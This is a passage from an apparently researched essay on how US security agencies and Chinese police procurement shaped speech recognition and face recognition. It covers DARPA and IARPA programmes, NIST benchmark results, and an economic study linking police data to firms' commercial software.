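| vapours | 0.6 | many few vapours | 0.040 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0072 |

On sound alone, the program would have chosen "any few vapours", but the word probabilities correct this to "any new papers". The program saves work by discarding the lower-scoring path to each word. It can reach "few" from "any", with a score of 0.300 × 0.2 = 0.06, or from "many", with 0.250 × 0.4 = 0.10. It drops the first path for good, because whatever comes after "few" would multiply both scores by the same amount. This procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, is guaranteed to find the best sequence without scoring every sequence separately. Dragon applied the idea to units much shorter than words and measured the sound a hundred times a second.

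Harpy combined features of the two earlier systems. Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes a single network like Dragon's but without the transition probabilities, so it specified which words could follow which but not how often they did. In the example, its grammar might leave out "few vapours". Harpy also followed only the few paths that scored close to the best one at each point, a method called beam search. This made it much faster, but it could discard the right sentence if the opening sounded unlikely.

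*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) presents Harpy as an early success for machine learning, but that description fits Dragon better. Harpy left out the probabilities that became central to later speech recognition through the work of Baker and a group at IBM. DARPA's targets thus helped produce an important method, but Harpy, the system that came closest to meeting them, had dropped part of it.

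Security agencies had also funded mathematics later used in speech recognition before DARPA had a speech programme. The National Research Council notes that other researchers credit the theory of hidden Markov models to L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government. Morgan's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the approach to government research on cryptography in the 1960s, which was not funded for the purpose of recognising speech.

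### A disputed success

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated its Harpy speech recognition system in September 1976. Harpy recognised a 1,011-word vocabulary for requesting documents, with a semantic error rate of 5%, and ran about ten times faster than the target required. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

But the test was narrow. Alspector and Dietterich note that the recordings came from a fixed set of five speakers and that the range of possible sentences was small. Reddy's figures show how much the grammar mattered. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, had a semantic error rate of 16% with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one. Harpy also depended on sound patterns tuned to each speaker. Its error rate on strings of digits was 2%, but it rose to 7% with general patterns for twenty speakers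 and as much as 11% over the telephone.

DARPA and its contractors had not settled the details of testing at the start, so they could not agree on whether Harpy had succeeded. Some researchers, including DARPA managers, thought the programme had missed its objectives, and DARPA ended it without going on to the second five years. J. C. R. Licklider, who had advised on the targets, later said the project had met its main objectives but had not produced an impressive enough device. Others thought DARPA had set short-term milestones too early for an immature field. According to Cieri and colleagues, DARPA did not fund such research again for ten years.

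Companies continued speech research without DARPA. Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, joined IBM in 1975, where Frederick Jelinek's group was building statistical models of word sequences. The Bakers' program could recognise 1,000 words in connected speech but took about an hour to decode a sentence. IBM aimed at office dictation, while Bell Laboratories worked on recognisers for the telephone network. In the early 1990s, AT&T began using one to handle operator calls in which the customer had to say one of a few phrases, such as "collect". In both cases, the speakers were customers who wanted the machine to understand them. These projects suggest that dictation and simple telephone commands would have come first even without DARPA, though perhaps later.

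### Yearly evaluations

DARPA resumed speech research on a large scale in 1984, as part of its Strategic Computing programme. This time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to measure success, a change the National Research Council attributes to the argument over Harpy. DARPA (1987) records a March 1987 workshop at which the programme manager singled out performance evaluation and the need for data. NSA representatives attended, along with Carnegie Mellon, other contractors and Dragon Systems, the company the Bakers had founded in 1982.

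Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits the DARPA manager Charles Wayne with restarting the funding. He argues that, after Pierce's attacks, no American programme could have won funding without an emphasis on evaluation. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, also credit Jelinek at IBM with developing the common task method, which DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data then helped to spread. They note that a shared test set let researchers check an idea every hour instead of waiting for results twice a year.

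The usual score was word error rate. To compute it, a program lines up the output with a correct transcript, then counts the words that the system substituted, inserted or left out:

word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct transcript

*Babel* (Harper, 2011) gives the example of "it is hard to recognize speech" being transcribed as "it's hard to wreck a nice beach". With "it's" scored as correct, the transcript has two substitutions and two insertions against six spoken words, a word error rate of 67%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough words.

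### From read speech to telephone calls

In the first tasks, volunteers read out queries about a naval database or asked a computer about flights, which was closer to commanding a computer than to spying. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, describes the next step, which was close to dictation and used a large collection of speech based on the *Wall Street Journal*.

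Both DARPA's contractors and outside laboratories took part in its 1993 tests. On newspaper text read aloud, the French laboratory LIMSI, which had no DARPA contract, had the lowest word error rate, according to *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994). Its lead over Cambridge University was not statistically significant, nor was Cambridge's over Carnegie Mellon. Foreign teams had caught up with the Americans on DARPA's own test, though with training data that DARPA had paid for.

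Later tasks moved towards speech that nobody had produced for a computer.

| Task | Year of test | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about flights, spoken to a computer | 1993 | 13.2% of answerable questions |
| Broadcast news in English | 1997 | 16.2% of words |
| Broadcast news in English | 1998 | 13.5% of words |
| Telephone calls in English | 1997 | 44.9% of words |
| Telephone calls in English | 2000 | 25.4% of words |
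| Telephone calls in Mandarin | 2000 | 57.1% of characters |

The news figures come from *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998), and the 2000 telephone figures come from NIST (2000). The 1997 telephone figures come from a table of NIST results published by ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University. The two English telephone tests used different recordings, so the fall from 44.9% to 25.4% is an imprecise measure of progress.

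The 1997 results also show why intercepted calls were so difficult to transcribe. The best error rate was 35.1% on Switchboard-II, whose callers were mostly strangers, and 53.7% on CallHome, whose callers were mainly relatives and friends. People who know each other well leave more unsaid and pronounce words less carefully, and many calls that interest an intelligence agency are between such people. In 2000, ISIP treated an error rate below 10% as acceptable and warned that performance in the field was typically two to four times worse than in evaluations.

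Transcription of broadcast news was useful to civilian customers, such as companies that make subtitles, and to agencies that monitor foreign media. Other tests in NIST's *Benchmark Tests* point more clearly to eavesdropping. From 1996 NIST evaluated programs that identify who is speaking and in which language. A dictation program seldom needs either ability, because its user can enter a name and choose a language. Banks have a use for speaker recognition, but they can ask a customer to cooperate. The 2004 tests in NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* included news and telephone speech in Mandarin and Arabic, the two languages that DARPA wanted for translation.

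DARPA therefore steered what researchers worked on and made recognizing conversational speech a standard problem long before most companies needed to do it. But conversation was so much harder to recognize than dictation that dictation still matured first.

### Intercepted calls and Babel

Intelligence agencies used speech recognition before it could produce good transcripts of calls. In 2015 The Intercept reported on internal NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. They describe software, used in places including Iraq and Afghanistan, that made rough transcripts and phonetic indexes of calls so that analysts could search them by keyword. By about 2006 NSA staff were calling this "Google for Voice". The files also show that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, assessed speech-to-text software in 2009. They do not show what share of intercepted calls either agency processed with such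 software.

Keyword search can succeed where transcription fails, because speakers repeat important words. Suppose a recogniser catches 40% of the mentions of a name. If callers say the name five times and the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one mention is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. In practice the chance is lower, since a system that was not trained on a name may miss it every time. By about 2000, searching recorded news worked well enough that Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees called three years of NIST tests "a success story" in *The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track*.

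IARPA's Babel programme worked on keyword search for languages that speech researchers had neglected. Harper's briefing describes an agency acquiring thousands of hours of speech in a language that has suddenly become important, when few analysts understand the language and no software exists for it. About 330 languages had more than a million speakers, but researchers had studied only a few of them closely. Building a system for a new language took months or years.

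Each year, Babel's teams practised on some languages and then faced a surprise one. Over four years, the teams were meant to cut the time for building a system from four weeks to one, while receiving transcripts for less and less of the training speech. Much of the speech came from streets, vehicles and other noisy places. The programme did not include machine translation.

The score started at 1 and fell with missed words and false alarms:

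value = 1 − average over search terms of (share of mentions missed + w × false-alarm rate)

The weight *w* is large because false alarms can swamp an analyst who searches for rare words. It is about 1,000 if each term has a prior probability of one in 10,000. Suppose callers mention a term ten times in ten hours of speech, and the system finds four of the mentions and raises three false alarms. Its miss rate is 0.6, and its false-alarm rate is about 3/36,000, counting one opportunity per second. Multiplying the false-alarm rate by *w* gives about 0.083, so the score is 1 − 0.6 − 0.083, or about 0.32. Babel's minimum target was 0.3, so this system would pass despite missing more than half of the mentions. An analyst with nobody to listen to the recordings might accept that performance, though no dictation customer would.

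Babel is the best candidate for a case in which security agencies steered speech technology. Harper noted that few researchers had entered the non-English parts of NIST's keyword-search test in 2006, and companies had little commercial reason to find words in noisy calls in such languages. IARPA's later MATERIAL programme continued this work, and NIST's *OpenASR20 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2020) invited outside teams to take part in a smaller version for languages with little data. Nobody can observe how soon companies would have done this work by themselves.

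### Dragon, Nuance and Siri

The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow to bring simple products to market. At first, their own company, Dragon Systems, earned its income from custom projects, government research contracts and software that recognized separately spoken words. In 1986 DARPA gave it the first of several contracts, for research on connected speech with large vocabularies. In 1990 the company introduced Dragon Dictate 30K, which required users to pause between words. Some of its buyers were disabled people.

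By July 1997 Dragon was selling NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released ViaVoice in August after rushed development, and the two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. The civilian lag, meaning the time from the start of a security programme to a widely used civilian product that draws on it, was 26 years from the 1971 programme, or 13 from the return of funding in 1984. IBM's quick response suggests that the final product did not depend on Dragon's DARPA contracts, but IBM had also taken part in DARPA's programmes, so it was not a fully independent rival. Both companies had also been waiting for faster desktop computers.

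Nuance Communications was a spin-off from SRI International (formerly the Stanford Research Institute), a DARPA contractor since the 1960s. The broker Charles Schwab used Nuance's technology for a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities. In 2005 Nuance merged with ScanSoft, which had acquired Dragon's dictation software, so one company now held commercial products descended from the work of two DARPA-funded groups.

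SRI also led one of the two main teams in Personal Assistant that Learns (PAL), a DARPA programme that began in 2003. Its system, CALO, helped office workers by sorting email, scheduling meetings and recording what people had agreed to do. Some CALO researchers helped to found a company called Siri. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put its assistant on the iPhone in October 2011, eight years after PAL began. Nuance supplied the assistant's early speech recognition.

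It is less clear how much of CALO went into Siri. Alspector and Dietterich call Siri the programme's most visible spin-off, but they also write that its founders wanted users and businesses to teach the assistant new procedures, which the finished product did not allow. They consider the part of CALO that learned procedures more influential, and it went into an Army command system. DARPA funded the team's training and probably gave Apple a head start. But Google already offered voice search on phones in 2008, and several companies had assistants by 2014. DARPA's funding probably sped up voice assistants by a few years, since smartphone makers would have wanted them anyway.

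### Did shared tests delay neural networks?

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers, who disagreed sharply about benchmarks. Some complained that funders had stopped supporting ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed this for the decline of neural networks until 2011. Modern speech recognition depends on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many numerical weights. Other interviewees said that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas" or helped the field give up elegant methods that did not work.

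The complaint has some merit. A method that needs ten years to mature will lose many yearly tests first, and a team whose next contract depends on its score has good reason to improve the standard system. But sponsors did not exclude neural networks. DARPA started an eight-year neural network programme in 1988, and Alspector and Dietterich report that the networks proved clearly superior in its speech recognition tests. Pallett and colleagues cite a system from the 1993 evaluation that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model. Researchers tried a similar combination on telephone speech at a 1996 workshop at Johns Hopkins University.

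Limited computing power better explains most of the delay. Networks of the 1990s usually had two layers of adjustable weights, because the computers and data of the time were inadequate for training much deeper ones. Competing statistical methods also had better theoretical foundations. When deeper networks became practical, the shared tests helped them spread. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used one to reduce the word error rate on a standard telephone test from 27.4% to 18.5%, and other laboratories could see at once how large that gain was.

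If Church is right, DARPA would not have funded speech research at all in the 1980s without yearly tests, so it would not have given unusual ideas patient funding either. That would have left the research to companies such as IBM and AT&T, and to sponsors abroad. Smaller teams would also have struggled to get enough data, which even the largest companies could not easily afford, according to a 1993 assessment quoted by Cieri and colleagues. DARPA's shared collections let universities compete, including those that worked on neural networks.

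### Speech technology in 2025 and 2026

Commercial demand took over during the 2010s. *Twenty-Five Years of Evolution in Speech and Language Processing* (2023) attributes the rapid progress of the preceding decade largely to deep learning, large datasets, computing power and demand for applications. In December 2015 Microsoft began a project to match human accuracy on conversational speech, starting with Switchboard, a test that came from DARPA's programmes (*Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, 2015). Two years later it reported an error rate of 5.1%, close to that of professional transcribers. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts, changed the official scoring and found that even ordinary commercial systems could then score below 5%. Companies had solved the agencies' problem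 for clear English calls between strangers.

Training has also grown in scale. Babel planned to give its teams between about 10 and 80 hours of speech in a surprise language. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. In November 2025 Meta released a system for more than 1,600 languages, far more than Babel attempted, although accuracy varies widely among them. Siri has also moved away from its origins. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version.

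Security agencies still have needs that few phone users share, such as transcribing two-way radio through heavy interference, and the Linguistic Data Consortium has collected recordings of such speech. For most other work, agencies can adapt what companies have built. OpenAI and Meta published the weights of their speech recognisers, so an agency can run them on its own closed network without commissioning a system or telling the developer which language it is listening to.

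## Face recognition in the United States

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to work out who someone is. In verification, it checks one face against one stored photograph, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, it searches a database, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots. The CIA very probably paid for the first face recognition research, in the 1960s, and security agencies sponsored the main public tests from the 1990s on. But error rates fell steeply again after 2013, when developers adopted neural networks, and by then Facebook and Google were developing the technology for their own purposes.

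### Woodrow Bledsoe's experiments

In 1960 Woodrow Bledsoe, a mathematician who had worked on nuclear weapons, co-founded a small company called Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, California. He had helped invent a method for reading printed letters by computer, but *The Secret History of Facial Recognition* (Raviv, 2020) reports that he offered it to an insurance company and a magazine without winning a contract. In January 1963 he proposed a face recognition study to the King-Hurley Research Group. A machine would store pictures of ten people and then recognise new pictures of them. King-Hurley agreed within a month.

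Thirteen months later, the machine could not recognise anybody, because hair, expression and age changed a picture too much for programs that compared patterns of light and dark. *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963), a proposal to which Bledsoe added his results in March 1964, concluded that the computers and methods of the day could not recognise people from a large group.

He then tried measurements, as French police had done with criminals' bodies in the nineteenth century. Two teenagers took 22 measurements, such as the width of the mouth, from each of 122 photographs of about 50 people. A program by his colleague Helen Chan Wolf matched every set of measurements to the right photograph. The computer mostly failed when the team tried to make it find the noses and lips itself.

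Bledsoe's most successful test came in 1967, after he had moved to the University of Texas. He and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute used two photographs each of about 400 white men. Operators marked 46 points on every photograph with an electronic stylus. The program rotated each head mathematically to face forward, scaled it so that the pupils were always the same distance apart, and compared the distances between features. Not counting the marking, it took about three minutes to do a task similar to one that took the fastest of three people six hours. Students in an earlier experiment had marked 40 photographs an hour, and at that rate 100 photographs would take two and a half hours. An agency would have to mark each stored picture only once.

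Bledsoe addressed his reports to King-Hurley, which establishes that it was the client. The evidence linking King-Hurley to the CIA comes from lawsuits in the 1970s, a 1978 *Washington Post* article and a 1979 book, which identify it as a front that bought aircraft for the agency. Other evidence is consistent with CIA involvement. In 2009 the CIA released a history of its research office that describes a pattern recognition project from fiscal 1965. The project aimed at a "man-machine" system, a term Bledsoe used for his method. Censors removed the details, and the surviving text does not mention faces. Bledsoe wrote to that office's chief of analysis about face recognition in the same year. Raviv also found a 1967 CIA document about an outside contract for a system that would cut search time a hundredfold, which is roughly what Bledsoe and Hart achieved. The CIA will neither confirm nor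 deny any connection.

The agency did not publish the 1967 results, and Hart cited "government reasons." Raviv argues that Bledsoe's turn to facial features set the field's course for decades, but few researchers could have read the work. Takeo Kanade, who built the first fully automatic system in Japan in 1973, had his own collection of 850 photographs, mostly from a world's fair. He may well have arrived at facial measurements independently.

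### How a computer matches two faces

A modern system finds the face in a picture, straightens it and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it so that the vectors for two pictures of the same person become more similar and those for pictures of different people become less similar. The network can then compare people who were not in its training photographs.

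One common measure of similarity between vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

In a simplified, made-up example, the three-number vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) represents the stored photograph. All vectors in the example have length 1, so the score for two photographs is the sum of the products of their vectors' corresponding numbers. The system reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses.

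| New photograph | Vector | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, clear | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | Match | Match |
| Lookalike | (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) | 0.74 | False match | No match |
| Same person, blurred | (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) | 0.58 | Match | False non-match |
| Another stranger | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | No match | No match |

No threshold gets all four right, because the lookalike scores higher than the blurred picture of the right person. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches and more false non-matches. Better software reduces both kinds of error by separating the scores for pictures of the same person from the scores for pictures of different people.

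A false-match rate that is excellent for a phone can be useless for a large database. In NIST results of March 2026, an algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at a false-match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Suppose police search 10 million photographs at those rates. Each search makes 10 million comparisons and therefore produces about ten false matches. If the police run 1,000 searches, and the person they want is in the database in 250 of them, they get

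250 × 0.9892 ≈ 247 correct matches and 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 false ones.

Only about 2.4% of the matches are right. To get one false match per 1,000 searches, the police would need a false-match rate of one in 10 billion, and the higher match threshold this requires would make the system miss more of the people they are looking for. The calculation treats every pair of strangers as equally easy to confuse, but real errors cluster among lookalikes and poor photographs.

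For this reason NIST scores identification in two ways. For investigations, the software lists the most similar faces for a person to check, and the score depends on whether the right face is near the top. For automatic use, the software must return only strong matches. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports very different error rates for the two uses. With 12 million people in the database, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When NIST allowed a false alarm in just one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, even the best algorithm missed the right person in 10.7% of searches for people who were.

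### FERET and the vendor tests

Universities were studying face recognition again by the early 1990s. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland at MIT published a method called eigenfaces, which describes each face as a mixture of standard patterns. But research groups tested their programs on their own small collections of photographs, so nobody could tell whose worked best.

The Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office ran the Face Recognition Technology programme, FERET, through DARPA from 1993 to 1997 to develop software that could help security, intelligence and police staff. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* lists three components: sponsored research on algorithms, a shared database, and tests to measure progress and find directions for further work. The database grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, and the testers withheld part of it from developers.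 FERET thus applied the common task method, already used in speech recognition, to face recognition.

In the last FERET tests, the best algorithms ranked the right person first for about 96% of pictures taken in the same session as the stored one, and for about 52% of those taken more than a year before or after it. The program FaceIt placed first in all four categories of one FERET test, and Laser Focus World's *IMAGE RECOGNITION* notes that it was already on sale for ordinary Windows 95 computers. A small commercial market therefore existed before the programme's results could have created one.

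The Counterdrug office, DARPA and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, then turned to testing finished products. Blackburn, Phillips and Bone (2001) reported on the first round in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000*. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA Patriot Act required further testing, as Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) explains. The 2002 round used 121,589 images of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications, making it a far larger test than FERET. The best product verified 90% of people indoors at a false-match rate of 1%, according to *Facial Recognition Study Released*. The best result outdoors was about 50%.

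Error rates fell sharply even before the switch to neural networks. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the best systems wrongly rejected about 20% of people in 2002 and about 1% in NIST's 2006 test. Between the two tests, several security agencies sponsored the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, which gave developers 50,000 recordings. The 2006 photographs were also sharper than the visa pictures used in 2002, so better software explains only part of the improvement. Still, the improvement is good evidence that agency programmes sped up progress in recognising posed portraits.

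### The fall in errors after 2013

Searching a large database of mugshots remained difficult. In 2018 NIST repeated its 2013 test exactly, with the same 1.6 million people, so the results from those two years can be compared more directly than usual. The table gives the lowest miss rates.

| Measure | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
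| Missed, with false alarms in 0.1% of searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

From 2010 to 2013, by contrast, the Japanese company NEC reduced its misses by about 30%, and other developers by around 10%. Grother and colleagues attribute the change to developers replacing their old algorithms with deep convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features from examples in many successive layers. NIST could not look inside the programs it tested, and a later report, NIST (2020), bases this explanation on discussions with developers. Developers have no obvious reason to be wrong about which method they switched to, and the breadth of the improvement supports them, since at least 28 developers now beat the best algorithm of 2013.

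Facebook and Google had published influential systems of this kind a few years earlier. Facebook's DeepFace (2014) learned from 4.4 million photographs of about 4,000 users. Its developers trained the network to name those people, then used the values in one of its inner layers as the vector for any new face. Google's FaceNet (2015) used between 100 million and 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. It learned the vectors directly from groups of three pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else. Training adjusted the network until

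distance between the matching pair + margin < distance to the other person

held for as many groups as possible. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a university test that asks whether two news photographs show the same person, DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time and FaceNet 99.63%. Google's error rate was about a seventh of Facebook's, but its method and its data both differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra photographs contributed.

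Private photo collections gave these companies an early advantage, but other developers managed without them. The leaders in NIST's 2018 tables included Microsoft and the Chinese company Yitu. Yitu sold to the Chinese police, which were a separate source of demand. Developers could also collect pictures of public figures from the web, as in MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset that the Federation of American Scientists describes as having ten million images of about 100,000 people. Both the private and the public collections therefore came largely from the internet's growth.

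Through NIST's tests, the agencies had some influence on what developers did with neural networks, but little on their arrival. Grother and colleagues considered Labeled Faces in the Wild an easy task because it involves no search and tolerates many false matches. Background checks and intelligence searches need very few false alarms across millions of faces. NIST designed its 2018 evaluation partly to measure this, and gave developers technical feedback after each phase.

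### Janus

IARPA started its Janus programme in 2014 to recognise faces in unposed photographs and video. Documents that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained through a lawsuit show that FBI and Defense Department officials worked closely with academic researchers on such software. According to an account republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, they hoped to identify people from street cameras and drones.

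The Janus programme's first public test set, from 2015, contained pictures and video of 500 people. Human workers located the faces, so it included profiles and other awkward views that the automatic detectors of the time often missed. At a false-match rate of 1%, an existing US government system accepted about 41% of genuine pairs. By 2018 a neural network from Oxford University accepted about 97%. Janus had helped to pay for Oxford's work, including a public training set of 3.3 million photographs, which gave researchers outside the internet companies data to work with. Their systems also scored better on the test if they could handle difficult views. But Facebook published DeepFace, which used a neural network, in the year Janus began, so the programme cannot have been responsible for the new approach.

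### Phones, borders and shops

Consumer uses developed alongside these programmes. Facebook began suggesting names for people in users' photographs in 2010. In 2017 Apple introduced face unlocking on the iPhone, using an infrared camera that also measures the shape of the face, and said the chance of a random stranger unlocking the phone was below one in a million. This came 24 years after FERET began, but the gap is a poor measure of how far civilian use lagged, because Apple's system owed much more to neural networks and new sensors than to FERET. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 131 million Americans now use face recognition every day.

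In September 2014 the FBI declared its Next Generation Identification system fully operational. Tucker (2014) describes it as a billion-dollar database that combined fingerprints with face recognition and other measurements. The bureau had therefore committed to buying face recognition before neural networks made searches of millions of mugshots reliable. At the border, face recognition is optional for US citizens, and the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. It is mandatory for non-citizens, whose photographs the government keeps for 75 years.

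Shops also bought the technology early. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, often with poor photographs and badly trained staff. Employees confronted innocent customers, and federal regulators later banned the company from using it in its shops for five years. Police have made similar mistakes with better software. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after false matches had been documented in the United States. In one case, officers arrested Christopher Gatlin based on a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face, and he spent 17 months in jail.

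NIST's recent results show how accurate the software has become on suitable photographs. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of people when false alarms occurred in 0.1% of searches. The best figure in the 2018 table was 1.6%, though the two results may involve databases of different sizes. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier to governments, announced a top result in NIST's latest identification test. The verification results from March cover more than 350 algorithms, and Biometric Update lists QazSmartVision, Paravision and Cloudwalk among the leaders. Agencies can now buy accurate matching of clear, front-facing photographs from many companies.

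### Steering before 2014, following afterwards

The CIA's apparent support for Bledsoe was an attempt to steer research, since he had found no commercial customer even for software that read letters. It had little effect on which AI capabilities matured first, because the computer still needed people to mark the faces and secrecy kept other researchers from building on the results.

Security agencies more likely sped up face recognition by some years than changed the order in which its capabilities matured. The case that they changed the order is strongest for 1993 to 2006, when they paid for shared photographs and tests while the commercial market was small. Software first worked well on posed portraits like those in visa and police files, and only later on holiday snapshots, which mattered more to consumers. But portraits would probably have come first anyway, because the lighting and the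 angle of the head vary less, which makes them easier to recognize.

From 2014, the agencies mostly followed internet companies, which had their own uses for face recognition, far more photographs than FERET had collected, and a method that also worked for other kinds of image. IARPA could still direct researchers towards faces seen from the side or from a drone, and its Janus program probably led to those capabilities sooner. The change in method improved ordinary mugshot searches for the FBI and local police, who had done little to bring it about.

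## Face recognition in China

After 2014, American agencies mostly bought face recognition that internet companies had made possible. Chinese police were buying it on a large scale in the same years, and their suppliers could gain access to video of millions of people in the street, which no shop or bank could offer. Economists have used this market to measure how a security contract affects a company's other products, an effect that can largely only be guessed at from the histories of translation and speech recognition.

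### The buyers

Most of the buyers are local. Each prefecture, the tier of government between province and county, signs its own contracts. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, count among the buyers the police, the offices behind surveillance projects such as Skynet, border and national security units, and bodies responsible for "stability maintenance" or "smart city" management. In August 2018, for example, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

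In 2014 the Chinese government signed 1,899 contracts for face recognition and bought 755,134 surveillance cameras, according to Beraja, Kao and colleagues. Their 2023 paper, *AI-tocracy*, reports 28,023 public security contracts with face recognition firms between 2013 and 2019, plus 6,557 from other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. That averages about 4,900 contracts a year, so the later years must have had far more than 2014. Camera purchases averaged 2,118 per prefecture per quarter, or about 2.9 million a year across 344 prefectures, nearly four times the 2014 figure.

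These numbers cover only part of the network. A working-paper version of the first study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), cites a forecast that China would have about 560 million public surveillance cameras by 2021, compared with 85 million in the United States.

### What a supplier gains from police data

Software that follows a face from one camera to the next has to learn from many images of the same person at different angles. Street cameras supply huge numbers of these images. A company that trains a network on them for the police can reuse the data, or the trained network, in a product that tracks shoppers through a store. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

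A contract also has a cost, because engineers who are working for the police cannot work on the product for shops. In simplified form, the effect of extra police data on a firm's commercial software is

reuse of data and algorithms + reuse of new skills and tools − staff and machines diverted to police work

The result could be positive or negative. It could also be close to zero if the firm can easily buy equally good data elsewhere.

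### Linking firms, contracts and software

Beraja and colleagues combined three sets of records. They first used two business databases to list 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms, checking the classification by hand against company descriptions and product lists. They then searched for those firms in nearly three million government procurement contracts and found that 1,095 had won at least one. Finally, they collected the firms' software registrations, which Chinese companies must file with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for new programs and major upgrades. The registration records seem thorough, since they included all 103 releases that Megvii, one of the largest firms, listed in its share prospectus.

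The registrations do not reliably state who a program is for, so the economists labelled 13,000 programs by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest into government, commercial and general software. "Visual recognition system for smart retail", for instance, counts as commercial. The network identified the customer correctly 72% of the time, which is not very high for three categories. But the main result barely changed when they counted only programs that the network classified with more confidence.

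They could not directly measure how much data each firm received, so they used cameras as a proxy. A contract counted as data-rich if it came from a prefecture that had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at signing. The first public security contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-poor for 532.

### The triple-differences comparison

The economists then estimated an equation of this form for every firm and half-year:

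programs released so far = firm effect + period effect + effect of any police contract + extra effect of a data-rich contract + error

The firm effect removes permanent differences between companies, such as having a talented founder. The period effect removes changes that affect the whole industry, such as a national subsidy. The third term removes what firms gain from any public security contract, including money and prestige. This leaves the extra effect of a data-rich contract. The method is called triple differences because it compares each firm before and after a contract, with other firms at the same time, and across the two types of contract.

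These are the estimated numbers of additional programs three years after a firm's first contract:

| Software for | Data-poor contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government customers | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

A data-rich contract thus led to about two more commercial products than a data-poor one, a 20% increase over the pre-contract level. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Since commercial and government software both increased, the data seem to have helped commercial work more than the diversion of staff hurt it.

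The comparison does not account for other changes that affected only the firms with data-rich contracts and happened at the same time as the contract. The estimate would also be too high if those firms had already been growing faster. In earlier periods, the gap in output between them and the other firms differed by 0.2 to 0.6 products from the gap in the half-year just before signing. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they are too imprecise to rule out slightly faster growth before the contract.

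### Rival explanations

Firms with data-rich contracts were older on average and had already released more software, 27 programs against 21. The contracts might also have differed in ways that had nothing to do with data. The economists tested several such explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Stronger firms won the data-rich contracts | Allow growth to vary with a firm's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software |
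| The contracts brought in more capital | Allow for the value of the contract |
| The customers were in richer markets | Allow for local income per head |
| The police wanted different work | Compare the wording of the contracts |
| A prestigious contract improved the firm's reputation | Look only at subsidiaries whose parent group already had a government contract |
| Political ties helped the firm | Leave out Beijing and Shanghai, then leave out contracts from the firm's home province |

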